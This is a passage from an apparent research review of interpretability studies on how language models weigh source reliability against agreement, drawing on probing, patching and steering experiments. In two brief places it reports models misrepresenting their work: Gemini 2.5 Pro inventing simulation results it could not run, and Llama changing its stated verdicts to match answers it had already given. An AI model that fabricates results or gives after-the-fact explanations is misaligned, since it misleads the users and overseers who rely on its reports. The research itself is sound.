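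The evidence from Apertus is less clear. The statement's tokens transferred at most 23% of the improvement, while the tokens after it, which end with the cue "Answer:", transferred 96% by layer 10. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to combine the fact with the negation at those later tokens, or to read a combination it had already formed. Laubrock points out that copying states shows where two versions of a model differ but not which computation made them differ. In the Gemma models, the statement's tokens transferred at most 19% in the 4B version and 45% in the 12B version, though the low probability of the answer words makes these figures less reliable. In all four models, the tokens after the statement transferred the improvement from about the middle layers onwards.

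Judging the affirmative statements about various facts requires no combination, so they serve as a comparison. OLMo 2's base model scored 1.79 on them, not far below its probe's 2.15, and assistant training raised its score only to 1.84. According to Laubrock, the number of facts the model knew limited these answers. In OLMo 2, then, the answers reflected a single quantity nearly as well as the probe did, but mostly failed to reflect a quantity that had to be combined with a negation. The hypothesis predicts this contrast, but the two sets also differ in their facts, and only OLMo 2 and Apertus judged the same kind of fact with and without "not".

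### Authorship as a case of misreading

Laubrock's main experiment gives better evidence that a model can misread what it represents. It used short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, each written either by a person or by an AI. Probes separated the human texts from the AI texts well in every model, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' own answers were mostly close to chance, and many ranked the texts in the wrong order. For example, after assistant training, Qwen3's answers had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments.

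Assistant training made the authorship judgments worse, lowering d′ by an average of 0.34 across the six model families. To look for a possible reason, Laubrock ran a keyword search on the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus. Each set had thousands of requests to judge whether a statement is true, but the search found none to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, though it could have missed some. This fits the idea that training improves the readout of the judgments it includes and may distort the readout of others.

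To test the idea directly, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 judgments of who wrote a news article. In a comparison condition, the labels on these judgments were random.

| Texts judged | Answers after correct labels (d′) | Answers after random labels (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same sources | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
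| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chats | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's judgments of news and textbook texts but pushed its judgments of chats below chance. The information about the chats was still present, since a probe trained on them scored 1.32, but the model's answers followed a different feature. Laubrock trained another probe on the original base model to recognise AI-written news. Its scores for the individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. This news probe ranked the chats in the wrong order because the properties that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in chats.

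The fine-tuned model therefore based its answers on a feature that it represented but that was wrong for the material. A model could similarly misread testimony if it learned in one setting that technical language goes with reliable sources, then used that cue where technical language goes with unreliable ones. Authorship is a single quantity, though, and counting words is enough to recover it. The experiment shows how a readout can reverse a judgment, but it doesn't show that any model has computed a signed product and then reversed it.

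Probes told genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with a d′ of 2.5 to 3.0, but the models' answers never rose above 0.86, even after assistant training. The base models mostly trusted positive reviews more than negative ones, which accounted for 41% to 90% of the variation in their judgments. Assistant training removed most of this preference in nearly every model, but the models still did not use the valid cues. The equivalent for testimony would be a model that represents the product of reliability and agreement but answers from agreement alone.

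Laubrock's results on stated base rates are also relevant to whether models combine the ingredients with the wrong weights. After training, most models shifted their log-odds by more than the ideal amount in response to the base rate, but their log-odds had also become more extreme in general. The standard deviation among texts of the same class was 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the trained ones. In units of this standard deviation, the effect of the base rate grew much less than the raw shift did, from between 0.9 and 3.3 to between 2.0 and 5.3.

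The size of the shift also depended on the prompt's wording. The trained Gemma 3 4B shifted by 10.65 when the prompt gave the share of AI texts first and by 5.61 when it gave the share of human texts first, compared with an ideal shift of 2.77. An interaction that is too large could therefore come from a readout that stretches every score, so a researcher would need to rule this out before concluding that a model overweights reliability.

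### An ingredient that disappears

A model can't form the product of reliability and agreement if it has already lost track of one of them. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) reports what may be such a loss. Its prompts show a workplace message thread in which four sources estimate customer retention, advertising returns or the prevalence of a disease, and the model has to produce its own estimate. In some versions, one source supports its figure with statistics that its study could not have produced, such as a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03% based on a sample of 2,400. An interval that narrow would need a sample in the millions.

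When the models reviewed this claim on its own, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. They found the flaw less often in the other subjects, particularly advertising. In the four-source thread, they hardly took it into account. When the other sources all disagreed with a source, impossible statistics increased that source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

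The researchers then trained probes on two open models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen and OLMo 3.1. The probes used the hidden state of the prompt's last token at layer 8 of 64. The researchers trained each probe to tell valid from impossible statistics in one subject, then tested it on another.

| What the probe separates | Prompt | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and impossible statistics | one source alone | 0.87 | 0.88 |
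| Valid and impossible statistics | four sources | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Sound methods and irrelevant jargon | four sources | 0.83 | 0.92 |

A score of 0.5 is chance. In the four-source prompts, the probes could still detect whether a source described a sound method, but not whether its statistics were possible. Other probes could detect whether the source gave any statistics. The last token apparently lacked one cue to the source's reliability, which supports the missing-ingredient explanation. This is also evidence from the hidden states that a model may represent an ingredient in a separate prompt but not while making the judgment.

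The single-source scores overstate how well the probes work, because Pradhan and Goley score each statistics probe by its AUC or by 1 minus its AUC, whichever is larger. A probe that ranks every case backwards therefore counts as perfect, and all the probes trained on disease prevalence ranked every case backwards in the other two subjects. Without this adjustment, the average single-source AUC is about 0.40 in Qwen and 0.46 in OLMo, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The models did not have one feature for "impossible statistics" that meant the same in every subject.

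The probes may instead have detected particular numbers. The valid and impossible versions describe the same method and differ only in a few figures, though the impossible version of the retention example also adds a p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect). The signal that disappeared in the four-source prompts could therefore have reflected those figures rather than a judgment that they were impossible. The probes also had to work across subjects, so they could have missed a signal specific to one subject.

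A chance-level probe score doesn't prove that the signal is absent either. A more flexible probe found nothing in the four-source prompts, but Pradhan and Goley say that a nonlinear signal too faint for their methods could remain. Shalev Merin's comparison of paired prompts recovered digits that ordinary probes mostly missed. That method would suit these prompts well because they differ so little from one another. The figures also remain in the text, so the model can use them if it reasons before answering. The safest conclusion is that the cue was not readable at the last token in a form that carried over between subjects.

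### Correct answers with no visible intermediate value

A model may have combined reliability and agreement even if a search of its hidden states doesn't find their product. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) studied two-step tasks, such as translating the opposite of an English word into Spanish or giving the birth year of a film's director. The model saw ten worked examples, then had to answer immediately. In the translation task, the word "bogus" has the intermediate value "authentic" and the answer "auténtico".

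On examples where a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters could do each of the two steps separately, it still failed the combined task 20% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. Larger models failed less often, but the failures did not disappear. These failures resemble the hypothesis in that the parts were available but the combination was not. However, in these tasks one step feeds into the next, whereas a signed product takes two separate inputs.

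The researchers then looked for the intermediate value in the hidden states of the 3-billion-parameter model. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to earlier layers to show which words rank highest there. A value scored 1 if it was the top word, ½ if it was second, and so on. They examined only examples in which the model could do both steps.

In the antonym task, the English opposite appeared clearly before its Spanish translation. In the film task, no trace of the director appeared, even when the model gave the correct birth year. The intermediate value was clearly present or clearly absent in most examples, with 82% scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. How strongly it appeared explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks. It also appeared in many examples the model got wrong, so a visible intermediate value was neither necessary nor sufficient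 for a correct answer.

The logit lens can only find values that correspond to words in the model's vocabulary. A director's name at least partly corresponds to such words, but a change of −0.41 in log-odds probably does not. The method could therefore miss a signed product that a probe trained on the interaction would find. A second decoding method gave similar results for the two-step tasks, but it also reads hidden states as words.

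In some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the model's representation of the input word approximated its representation of the answer well. The intermediate value appeared less in tasks where this approximation was better, and the quality of the approximation explained 65% of the variation between tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models treat such tasks as a single step, perhaps because training has made the whole mapping familiar.

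A shortcut that adds one fixed vector for a source's reliability and another for its agreement could not produce a signed product, because agreement would have the same effect whether or not the source was reliable. A model could still get the interaction right by memorising familiar combinations, such as a known liar's denial, or by combining the two values late in its computation, as Qwen2.5-7B may do with digit sums.

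If a probe finds no product of reliability and agreement in the hidden states, that is only weak evidence that the product is missing, unless the model's answers also show no interaction between the two. If the answers show none, the failed probe favours a missing product over a misread one, provided that reliability and agreement are both readable in the same hidden state and that the probe can find a product in models known to compute one.

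## Does the represented information cause the answer?

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so researchers also change the information and measure how the answer changes. The largest study to do this, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, covers twelve models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families. In more than ten million trials on eight subjects, from arithmetic to genetics, a tool or a user proposed an answer and the model then gave its own.

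### How a proposed answer shifts the odds

The researchers describe the effect of a proposal with a simple law. If a source proposes answer v, and y is some other answer, then

new log-odds of v over y = w × old log-odds + tilt

The prior weight, w, is the share of its earlier opinion that the model keeps. The tilt is the push that the proposal gives to v. Under Bayes' rule w is 1, and for a source of reliability r the tilt is

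log(r/(1 − r)) − log(e)

where e is the probability that the source, when it is wrong and y is the truth, names v in particular. A source therefore deserves less trust when it reports a mistake that it often makes. If its errors fall evenly on three wrong options, e is 1/3 and the tilt becomes log(3r/(1 − r)), the weight used earlier for four-option questions.

To measure the prior weight w, the researchers recorded nine models' log-odds for answers to arithmetic problems before and after each answer was proposed. The weights were between 0.20 and 0.65, so every model underweighted its earlier log-odds.

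This error can produce a wrong answer even when the model weights the source correctly. Suppose a model assigns 127 nine times the probability of 137, and a calculator then reports 137. If the report should triple the odds of 137, the probability of 137 against 127 should rise from 10% to 25%. With a prior weight of 0.4, it rises to 55%.

The prior weight also depended on the source, although under Bayes' rule the source should affect only the tilt. It ranged from 0.00 to 0.44 when the proposal came from a tool and from 0.30 to 0.85 when it came from a user. Gemma-4-E4B kept 0.60 of its earlier log-odds after a user's sentence and none of them after a tool's report. With equal tilts, an answer that started at 10% would therefore have log-odds 1.32 higher after the tool's report. In an experiment with only supporting reports, this could look like greater trust in the tool. The double difference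 avoids the problem because the prior cancels, but this study doesn't measure it, since its sources only propose answers and never deny them.

A low prior weight also affects how the models combine reports. Under Bayes' rule, the signed products of independent sources add. In these models, the combined effect of two different messages was smaller than the sum of their separate effects by 39% to 71% of the first message's effect, because the second message made the model discount the first.

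The law is only approximate. Proposing a number also raised the odds of other numbers, and only 31% to 60% of the total effect was on the proposed number.

### Checking an answer and using the result

The study uses separate prompts to test whether a model can generate an answer, check a proposed one, and use the result of the check when it answers. The gap between checking and using was widest in logic problems where the model has to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Checking a proposed assignment is much easier than finding one.

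All twelve models adopted invalid proposals 93% to 100% of the time. When asked to check the same proposals and allowed to write out their work, eleven models rejected 90% to 100% and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. The models still adopted 93% to 100% of the proposals they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted every invalid proposal when answering, even though it rejected all of them when checking.

These figures don't show that the models ignored a verdict they already held. When the check allowed only a one-word answer, ten of the twelve models did no better than chance on a set that included valid proposals. A model that needs written work to reach a verdict probably doesn't have that verdict when it answers directly. The check with written work also covered only invalid proposals, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. In a separate test on single clauses, which included satisfied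 ones, eleven models had a balanced accuracy of 67% to 100%, so most could do at least part of the check. Some models may also have been unable to find a better answer than the proposal. Ministral-3B, the weakest solver, found a valid solution to only 2.6% of the problems unaided.

The arithmetic problems give a fairer test because the researchers read the verdict from the log-odds of two possible replies, without having the model write out any work. They then compared proposals that the model had found equally plausible beforehand. When a user made the proposal, its effect on the answer grew by 0.23 to 0.57 for each unit by which the verdict favoured it. When a tool made the proposal, the effect grew by 0.08 to 0.50 per unit in eight models, and the growth was indistinguishable from zero in Llama-3.1-70B. Bayesian updating would give growth of 1 per unit if the verdict were well calibrated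 and added independent information.

Most of the models therefore seem to use their verdicts but give them too little weight, which fits the wrong-weights explanation better than a complete failure to combine. But in four of the nine models, the verdict barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. The result is also correlational, so whatever made a proposal look valid could have made it persuasive in some other way.

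### A check that one model uses and another does not

To find out whether a check causes the answer, the researchers used one that needs very little calculation. The answer to 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7, because 4 × 28 ends in 2 and 2 + 5 = 7. A report of 138 fails this check, while 137 passes it despite being wrong. Among wrong numbers that were equally plausible to Gemma-4-E4B beforehand, the model was more likely to adopt those that passed. Llama-3.1-8B showed no such difference.

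A linear probe on the hidden states could predict whether the proposed number passed, scoring 0.84 in Llama and 0.75 in Gemma, compared with about 0.47 for shuffled labels. The researchers then steered each model along the direction that separated passing numbers from failing ones.

| Result of steering | Gemma-4-E4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect relative to a random direction of equal length, in two sets of problems | 4.31 and 7.51 times | 0.84 and 0.83 times |
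| Largest change in the log-odds of the proposed number, over all layers tested | 4.10 | 0.19 |
| Change in the share of proposals adopted when the model writes its own answer | 37% to 53% | almost none |

In Gemma, steering worked in 18 layers, all in the upper two fifths of the network. In Llama, it did not work in any layer, even though the signal was more readable there than in Gemma, so a poor choice of layer can't explain the failure.

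The check's result is a form of agreement because it records whether a source's claim matches the model's own partial calculation. In Llama, this ingredient was readable but had almost no influence on the answer. This result goes further than the hypothesis, which allows each ingredient to affect the answer separately.

But the probe may have found a direction that only correlates with the one Llama uses. The researchers also steered with vectors up to three times as long as the hidden state itself, which takes a model far from its normal operation. The random directions control for general disruption, but they don't show that Gemma uses the signal to the same extent without steering.

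### Where the proposed answer enters

The same study traces how a proposed number reaches the answer. Before anyone proposed it, the most common wrong answer to a problem ranked first in the final layer's readout of Llama-3.1-8B on 48% of problems, compared with 13% for the correct answer. When a source proposed this wrong answer, it ranked first on 98%. The proposal worked mainly by raising the wrong answer's rank, since the correct answer's rank hardly changed.

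Llama's acceptance of a number fell from 86% to 33% when the prompt attributed that number to an unrelated problem, so Llama did not promote every number that appeared in the prompt. This comparison resembles the silent-bystander control because both prompts contain the number, but it counts as evidence in only one. In Qwen, however, the number received a larger boost when it was attributed to the unrelated problem.

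To locate the transfer, the researchers patched in hidden states from a run in which the source proposed a different wrong number, either at the tokens of the proposed number or at the position where the answer begins. In Llama's early layers, only the patch at the proposed number mattered. Its effect then declined while the effect at the answer position grew, and the two were equal at about layer 25 of 32 (79% of the way through). In Qwen3-8B, they were equal near layer 29 of 36 (81%). In both models, the average log-odds changed gradually across layers. Patching the answer position at any layer reversed the preference on at most 19% of Llama's 108 problems.

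Another experiment blocked attention, the mechanism by which one token draws on earlier tokens. Blocking all later tokens from attending to the proposed number in layers 20 to 28 reduced the probability of that number by a factor of about four. Blocking attention to randomly chosen words in the question made almost no difference. In seven models, blocking attention to the proposal between 62% and 88% of the way through the layers removed 39% to 71% of its effect. The method was less effective when the answer was a long list of numbers, because the model copies such answers out piece by piece and blocking the original leaves the later copies in place.

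If testimony follows the same path, a signed product would have to form at the answer position in a late layer, unless the model had already computed it where the testimony appears. A probe that reads the last token at an early layer could then miss the product. Pradhan and Goley's probes for impossible statistics, for example, read the last token at layer 8 of 64, so the signal could have reached that token in a later layer.

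Another test concerns methods that read hidden states as words. The researchers split each hidden state into two parts, one that matched words the model might later produce and one that did not. They then replaced one or both parts with the equivalents from a run in which the model had not adopted the proposal.

| Part replaced | Proposals adopted by Llama-3.1-8B, of 60 | Proposals adopted by Qwen3-8B, of 60 |
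|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 25 |
| Word-like part | 28 | 25 |
| Remainder | 0 | 15 |
| Both | 0 | 13 |

The word-like part had no effect on the decision, although it contained words such as "incorrectly". Khandelwal and Pavlick's failure to find some intermediate values with word-based methods is therefore weak evidence that those values were absent. The sharp result depends partly on how the states were split. When the researchers divided Llama's states into interpretable features in a different way, both parts carried most of the effect.

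Llama's explanations were no better a guide to what caused its answers, because its stated verdict on the proposed numbers changed to match the answer it had given. Before answering, it labeled 58 of the 60 proposed numbers correct in every condition. After answering, it labeled 29 correct if nothing had been replaced, and none if the replacement had stopped it from adopting them.

### Changing a belief and watching the recommendation

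In the flight study by Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, one internal quantity has to combine with information in the prompt, and the researchers check whether the answer follows the combination. The model recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. After each round it sees which flight the user preferred, so it can gradually infer what the user thinks of late departures, long journeys, stops and high prices. Each preference runs from −1 to +1. The ideal recommendation is the flight with the highest expected value:

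expected value = sum over the four features of (average believed preference × feature of the flight)

Every term is a product whose first factor can be positive or negative. A belief that the user dislikes long flights should count against a 14-hour flight but hardly at all against a short one.

The study compares three versions of Gemma 2 9B: one with no special training, one trained on the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, and one trained on the flights the user actually preferred. In the last round, the Bayes-trained model agreed with the exact program 84% of the time and the preference-trained model 69%, while the untrained model was close to the chance level of 33%. The researchers read these choices from the models' probabilities for the flight numbers, so the choices are direct answers.

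To change a belief, the researchers averaged the hidden states from 500 training examples in which, for example, the user most clearly liked long flights. They mixed this average in equal parts with the model's own states in eight consecutive layers, starting at the token where the user's fourth choice appears and covering the next 32 tokens. They did this in both directions for all four features, and compared the model's new recommendation with the exact program's recommendation after the same change of belief.

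The score averages two rates: how often the model switches to the correct flight when the new belief calls for a switch, and how often it keeps its recommendation when the new belief does not. A model that never switches scores 50%.

| Model edited | Source of the injected belief | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-trained | Bayes-trained | 77% |
| Bayes-trained | preference-trained | 61% |
| Preference-trained | Bayes-trained | 61% |
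| Preference-trained | preference-trained | 52% |

Random vectors of the same length changed almost no answers. More importantly, when the Bayes-trained model switched answers on prompts where it should have, it chose the correct one of the two other flights about 84% of the time. If the disturbance had only moved the model off its original answer, without favoring either alternative, the model would have chosen correctly about half the time.

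The score was at least 75% in all eight settings, so the model responded correctly to both positive and negative beliefs. A fixed push towards one flight number could not produce this result, because the correct flight depends on both the injected belief and the flights on offer. This result is the strongest causal evidence here that a model can multiply by an internal signed quantity when it answers directly. However, the model was specially trained on this task, and the experiment tested a preference for short flights, not the reliability of a witness.

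The preference-trained model comes closer to the failure in the hypothesis. Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to read its beliefs about the user, then calculated the expected values themselves. The resulting recommendations agreed with the exact program 78% of the time, 9 points more often than the model's own recommendations did. The same procedure gained only 2 points for the Bayes-trained model. The preference-trained model held information about the user that it did not fully use, but even perfect use of what the probes read would not have matched the exact program. Its beliefs were also less accurate than the Bayes-trained model's, which is why replacing them with that model's beliefs raised its score.

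In the Bayes-trained model, the edit worked best around layers 15 to 22 and had no effect in the upper layers, although probes could still read the belief there. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as a sign that readable information need not have a causal role. Another possible explanation is that the edit comes too late in the upper layers. If information about the belief has already reached later tokens, changing it at its original position would no longer affect the answer, just as patching the proposed number lost its effect in Llama's upper layers.

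The size of the edit also mattered. Editing only four tokens after the user's choice changed few recommendations, even across eight layers. The score never exceeded 59% when the edit added a steering vector instead of replacing part of the hidden state. The test in which Llama did not respond to the last-digit direction also used added vectors, so that result may partly reflect a weak method, although the same method worked in Gemma-4-E4B.

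The researchers also tested whether the model updates its belief after each round, as a step-by-step Bayesian would. They blocked attention so that each recommendation could draw only on the latest choice and whatever the model had stored with it. Agreement with the exact program fell from 84% to 56%. When the final recommendation could draw directly on all the earlier choices, but the model could not carry a belief from round to round, agreement fell only to 68%. The model seems to gather most of the evidence at the end, so there may be no running estimate for a researcher to patch.

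The results varied with the underlying model. The edit had a smaller effect in Llama 3.1 8B, and the score was near 50% in Qwen 2.5 7B, although probes could read the belief in both models. Calculating the expected values outside the model also helped Qwen about equally after either kind of training, by 7 and 6 points.

### Credible sources and competing answers

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) varied the credibility of a source and, in separate prompts, intervened on the hidden states. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B factual questions that the models could answer, together with a false claim from either Encyclopaedia Britannica or an anonymous Reddit post. The models reasoned in writing before answering.

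To measure how strongly the hidden states represented each answer, the researchers inserted those states into a separate prompt asking the model to describe them, then checked which answer the description named. The score is positive if the correct answer appears more often and negative if the false one does. Replacing Reddit with the encyclopaedia, a more credible source, moved both models' hidden states towards the source's false claim, lowering the median score from −0.22 to −0.40 in Gemma and from 0.27 to 0.20 in Llama.

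The measure partly reflects which words are in the prompt. Mentioning the false answer in an unrelated sentence lowered the score by 0.11 in Gemma and 0.12 in Llama. In Llama, that is larger than the effect of credibility. The false answer appeared in both source conditions, so its presence can't explain the difference between them. The models' written comments about the source might explain it, because the researchers measured the score while the models were reasoning.

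During the model's reasoning, the intervention repeatedly added a hidden state that represented the answer the model had not chosen. A trial counted as a success if the log-odds at the final answer moved towards the added answer, whether or not the choice changed. The success rate was between 67% and 85% on the factual questions and a set of ambiguous pronouns, compared with 50% by chance.

The researchers left sources out of these prompts because credibility could interfere with the intervention in unpredictable ways. They therefore showed separately that credibility affects the hidden states and that adding a representation of an answer shifts the final choice, but they did not show that credibility affects the choice through that representation. Adding a state that stands for "New York" could also make the model more likely to produce those words without changing how it weighs a claim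 about New York.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) apply a stricter idea of belief, using four criteria from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). A representation should be accurate, fit coherently with the model's other beliefs, work uniformly across subjects, and guide what the model does. Mendozza and Søgaard report that steering along the truth directions their probes had learned reliably changed the models' behaviour, so those directions meet the last criterion. Their most encouraging results came from single attention heads, the separate units through which a layer draws on earlier tokens. A researcher who finds no effect from a whole hidden state might therefore still find one in a smaller component. But a model could use a representation of truth that it didn't form by combining a source's reliability and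 agreement.

### Changing the two factors separately

None of these studies intervenes separately on reliability and agreement and then checks whether the answer follows their product. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* varies the source in the prompt but steers only along the last-digit check. Tsvilodub and colleagues change one factor inside the model and vary the other in the prompt, and they say their interventions do not show how the model combines its beliefs.

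In *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) manipulated two components separately, though they studied a different problem. In one example, they told models that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked the cup's actual colour. The researchers identified one component that selects between belief and reality and another that holds the colour.

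They then tested whether each component carried over between questions about belief and questions about reality. Swapping in the colour component moved the answer 87% to 95% of the way in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, while swapping in the selection component moved it at most 16%. The models therefore store the colour in a form common to both kinds of question, but select which colour to use separately for each kind.

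The same approach could separate a witness's reliability from what the witness said. Testimony would require more of the model, though, because selecting a colour is all-or-nothing, while reliability has to scale the effect of a report and sometimes reverse it. Swapping reliability would have to produce both changes to show that the answer depends on the product of reliability and agreement.

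## Do written reasoning, training or scale bring the combination about?

If a model represents both reliability and agreement but cannot multiply them in a single pass, it should do better when it can write out the steps. *Same Answer, Different Future* tests a similar prediction with a coin of unknown bias. The model has to combine which side past tosses favor with the number of tosses, much as a judge of testimony combines agreement with reliability.

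### How many tosses is a belief worth?

Suppose an observer who starts with no idea of the bias sees n tosses, a proportion π of them heads, and then m more tosses with a proportion κ of heads. Bayes' rule gives the probability p of heads on the next toss:

p − ½ = [n(π − ½) + m(κ − ½)] / (n + m + 2)

Each set of tosses contributes the number of tosses multiplied by the signed distance between the proportion of heads and one half. A model that used the proportion but ignored the number could still give a good first answer, because one head in 2 tosses and 32 heads in 64 both imply a probability of 50%. The difference appears only with new tosses. Sixteen more with 75% heads should raise the first estimate to 70% and the second to only 55%.

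The study therefore measures the weight of a belief by how well it resists new tosses. The researchers vary both proportions and fit a straight-line equation to the model's answers. In this equation, a is the effect of the old proportion and S is the effect of the new one. The weight is

w = m(a/S)

For a Bayesian who has seen n old tosses and m new ones, a is n/(n + m + 2) and S is m/(n + m + 2), so the weight w equals n. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 0.78, S is 0.20 and w is 64. If a model keeps all its answers too close to 50%, a and S shrink by the same factor and w stays the same, so the measure can distinguish this compression from a wrong weight.

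The researchers gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the same 64 tosses, either as a record of every outcome in order or as a summary of the numbers of heads and tails. The models then saw 16 new tosses and gave an estimate without reasoning. The researchers asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss. A Bayesian would answer both questions with the same percentage, so every weight in the table should be 64.

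| Model | Record, expected number | Summary, expected number | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models weighted the 64 tosses as if there were 20 to 53 of them when given a record, and 9 to 151 when given a summary. The errors went in both directions, so no single correction would fix them.

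The summaries also test multiplication more directly. Raising the stated number of tosses from 8 to 64 should multiply the summary's weight by eight. In the three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, it multiplied the weight by only 0.7 to 3.5, depending on the model and the question. These models hardly used the number, which is close to what the hypothesis predicts. When asked for the expected number of heads, Qwen3-32B raised the weight about fivefold and Qwen3.8-27B fifteenfold, so both used the number but changed the weight by the wrong amount.

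### Sources that are right 95% or 55% of the time

In another version, the prompt contained no old tosses. Instead, a source claimed that the probability of heads was s, and the prompt said that 95% or 55% of the source's earlier reports had been accurate. The study compares the answers with those of a Bayesian who thinks the source is right with probability r and otherwise uninformative. Before any tosses, this Bayesian's answer satisfies

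p − ½ = r(s − ½)

The combination is a signed product on the probability scale. As the claim varies, the answer should change with a slope of 0.95 for the good source and 0.55 for the weak one. An additive rule would give both sources the same slope.

| Model | Question | Slope, 95% source | Slope, 55% source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | either | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | next toss | 1.11 | 0.60 |
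| Qwen3-32B | expected number | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | expected number | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-3-27B | expected number | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Qwen3-8B's slopes have almost the right ratio, although they come from only 24 pairs of prompts. But when asked for the expected number of heads, the same model did not discount the weaker source at all. It can therefore weight a claim by the source's stated accuracy in a direct answer, but whether it does depends on the question.

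New tosses that contradict a source should also make the model abandon its claim, and do so sooner if the source is weak. After 16 tosses, Qwen3-32B kept 83% of the good source's claim and 45% of the weak one's. It was the only one of the six models tested that both discounted the weak source at first and dropped its claim faster. Qwen3-8B had not discounted the weak source under the expected-number question, yet it kept only 30% of that source's claim and 77% of the good one's. The stated accuracy must have been available to Qwen3-8B, since it affected the answer once there were tosses to weigh the claim against.

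The weight the models gave a source's claim also depended on the question. Llama-3.1-8B did not revise the claim at all when asked for the expected number, but gave it the weight of 54 tosses when asked about the next toss. The same change of question reduced the weight Qwen3-8B gave the claim from 288 tosses to 10.

### What the models write when they reason

The researchers then let Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B reason before answering the next-toss question. When answering directly, these models had given the 64 tosses the weight of 17 to 30 tosses in a record and 16 to 107 in a summary. After reasoning, they gave them the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form.

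In almost all of the written reasoning, the model stated the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. It often miscounted long records. After a record of 64 tosses, 64% to 79% of the answers matched the true total, compared with 94% to 99% after a summary. Counting a long record also used many tokens, with a median of 1,926 to 11,149 per answer.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested a harder kind of updating. They invented sets of eight proteins and told the model how likely each protein was beforehand, how its properties varied and what up to six experiments had measured. The model had to give a probability for each protein. In the simpler version, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities exactly.

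With reasoning off, all five open models in this test performed poorly. By the end, they gave the true protein a probability that was on average more than 30 percentage points lower than the one given by a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. One example shows the stronger models' usual error. Four proteins were equally likely at first, and one measurement practically ruled out two of them. The odds between the remaining two should then have been 96.7% to 3.3%, but Gemma-4-31B answered 64.3% to 35.7%. Its log-odds moved in the right direction, but by 0.59 instead of 3.38. The model seems to have given the evidence the wrong weight, although a single example can't show what rule it used.

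With reasoning on, the same model gave the exact answer. It listed the proteins and the measurement, calculated how probable the measurement was under each protein, multiplied by the prior and divided by the total. All three models with a reasoning mode came close to the Bayesian probabilities in this version of the task. Their remaining errors came from arithmetic mistakes or from reaching the token limit before the last step. Often a model had the right answer but kept checking it for thousands of tokens.

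Reasoning failed when the calculation was too hard to do in writing. In the difficult version, the properties depended on one another, and the probabilities required an integral with no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the problem correctly and proposed a simulation, but it had no way to run one and invented the results. It gave 85% to a protein whose probability should have been 26%, and 10% to the most probable protein, which should have been 36%. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it replaced whole distributions with their averages and gave zero probability to two proteins that should have been at 16% and 26%. Once it could run Python code, all four of its probabilities were within 1.5 percentage points of the reference values.

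A model can also do the arithmetic correctly but apply the wrong rule. *Same Answer, Different Future* classified the rules that models wrote down when given a source's claimed probability followed by new tosses.

| Rule in the written reasoning | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tosses and ignore the source | 54% | 26% | 43% |
| Mix the claim and the tosses in proportion to the source's stated accuracy | 21% | 10% | 47% |
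| Use the tosses to judge whether the source is right, then update | 18% | 46% | 6% |

Only the last rule is Bayesian. The models almost always added plain counts, but they applied different rules to testimony, even though the prompt stated its accuracy. Written reasoning can help a model multiply agreement by reliability only if the model first identifies that as the right rule. This may also be why the small Qwen and Gemma models in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* followed sources that were always wrong, even after reasoning in writing.

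### Did the model compute the product or read it?

When a model answers correctly after written reasoning, it might have used the additional tokens to form the combined value in its hidden states, or it might have written the value down and then read it from its own text.

The coin experiments are strong evidence that the models read their answers from their written reasoning. Between 98% and 100% of the answers were values that the model had already written. Miscounts test this further, because the written total then differs from the true one. Where the two totals implied different answers, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer for the written total in 179 of 183 cases, and Qwen3-32B in 33 of 38. In one case, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that contained 27, and answered 41% when the true count implied 42%.

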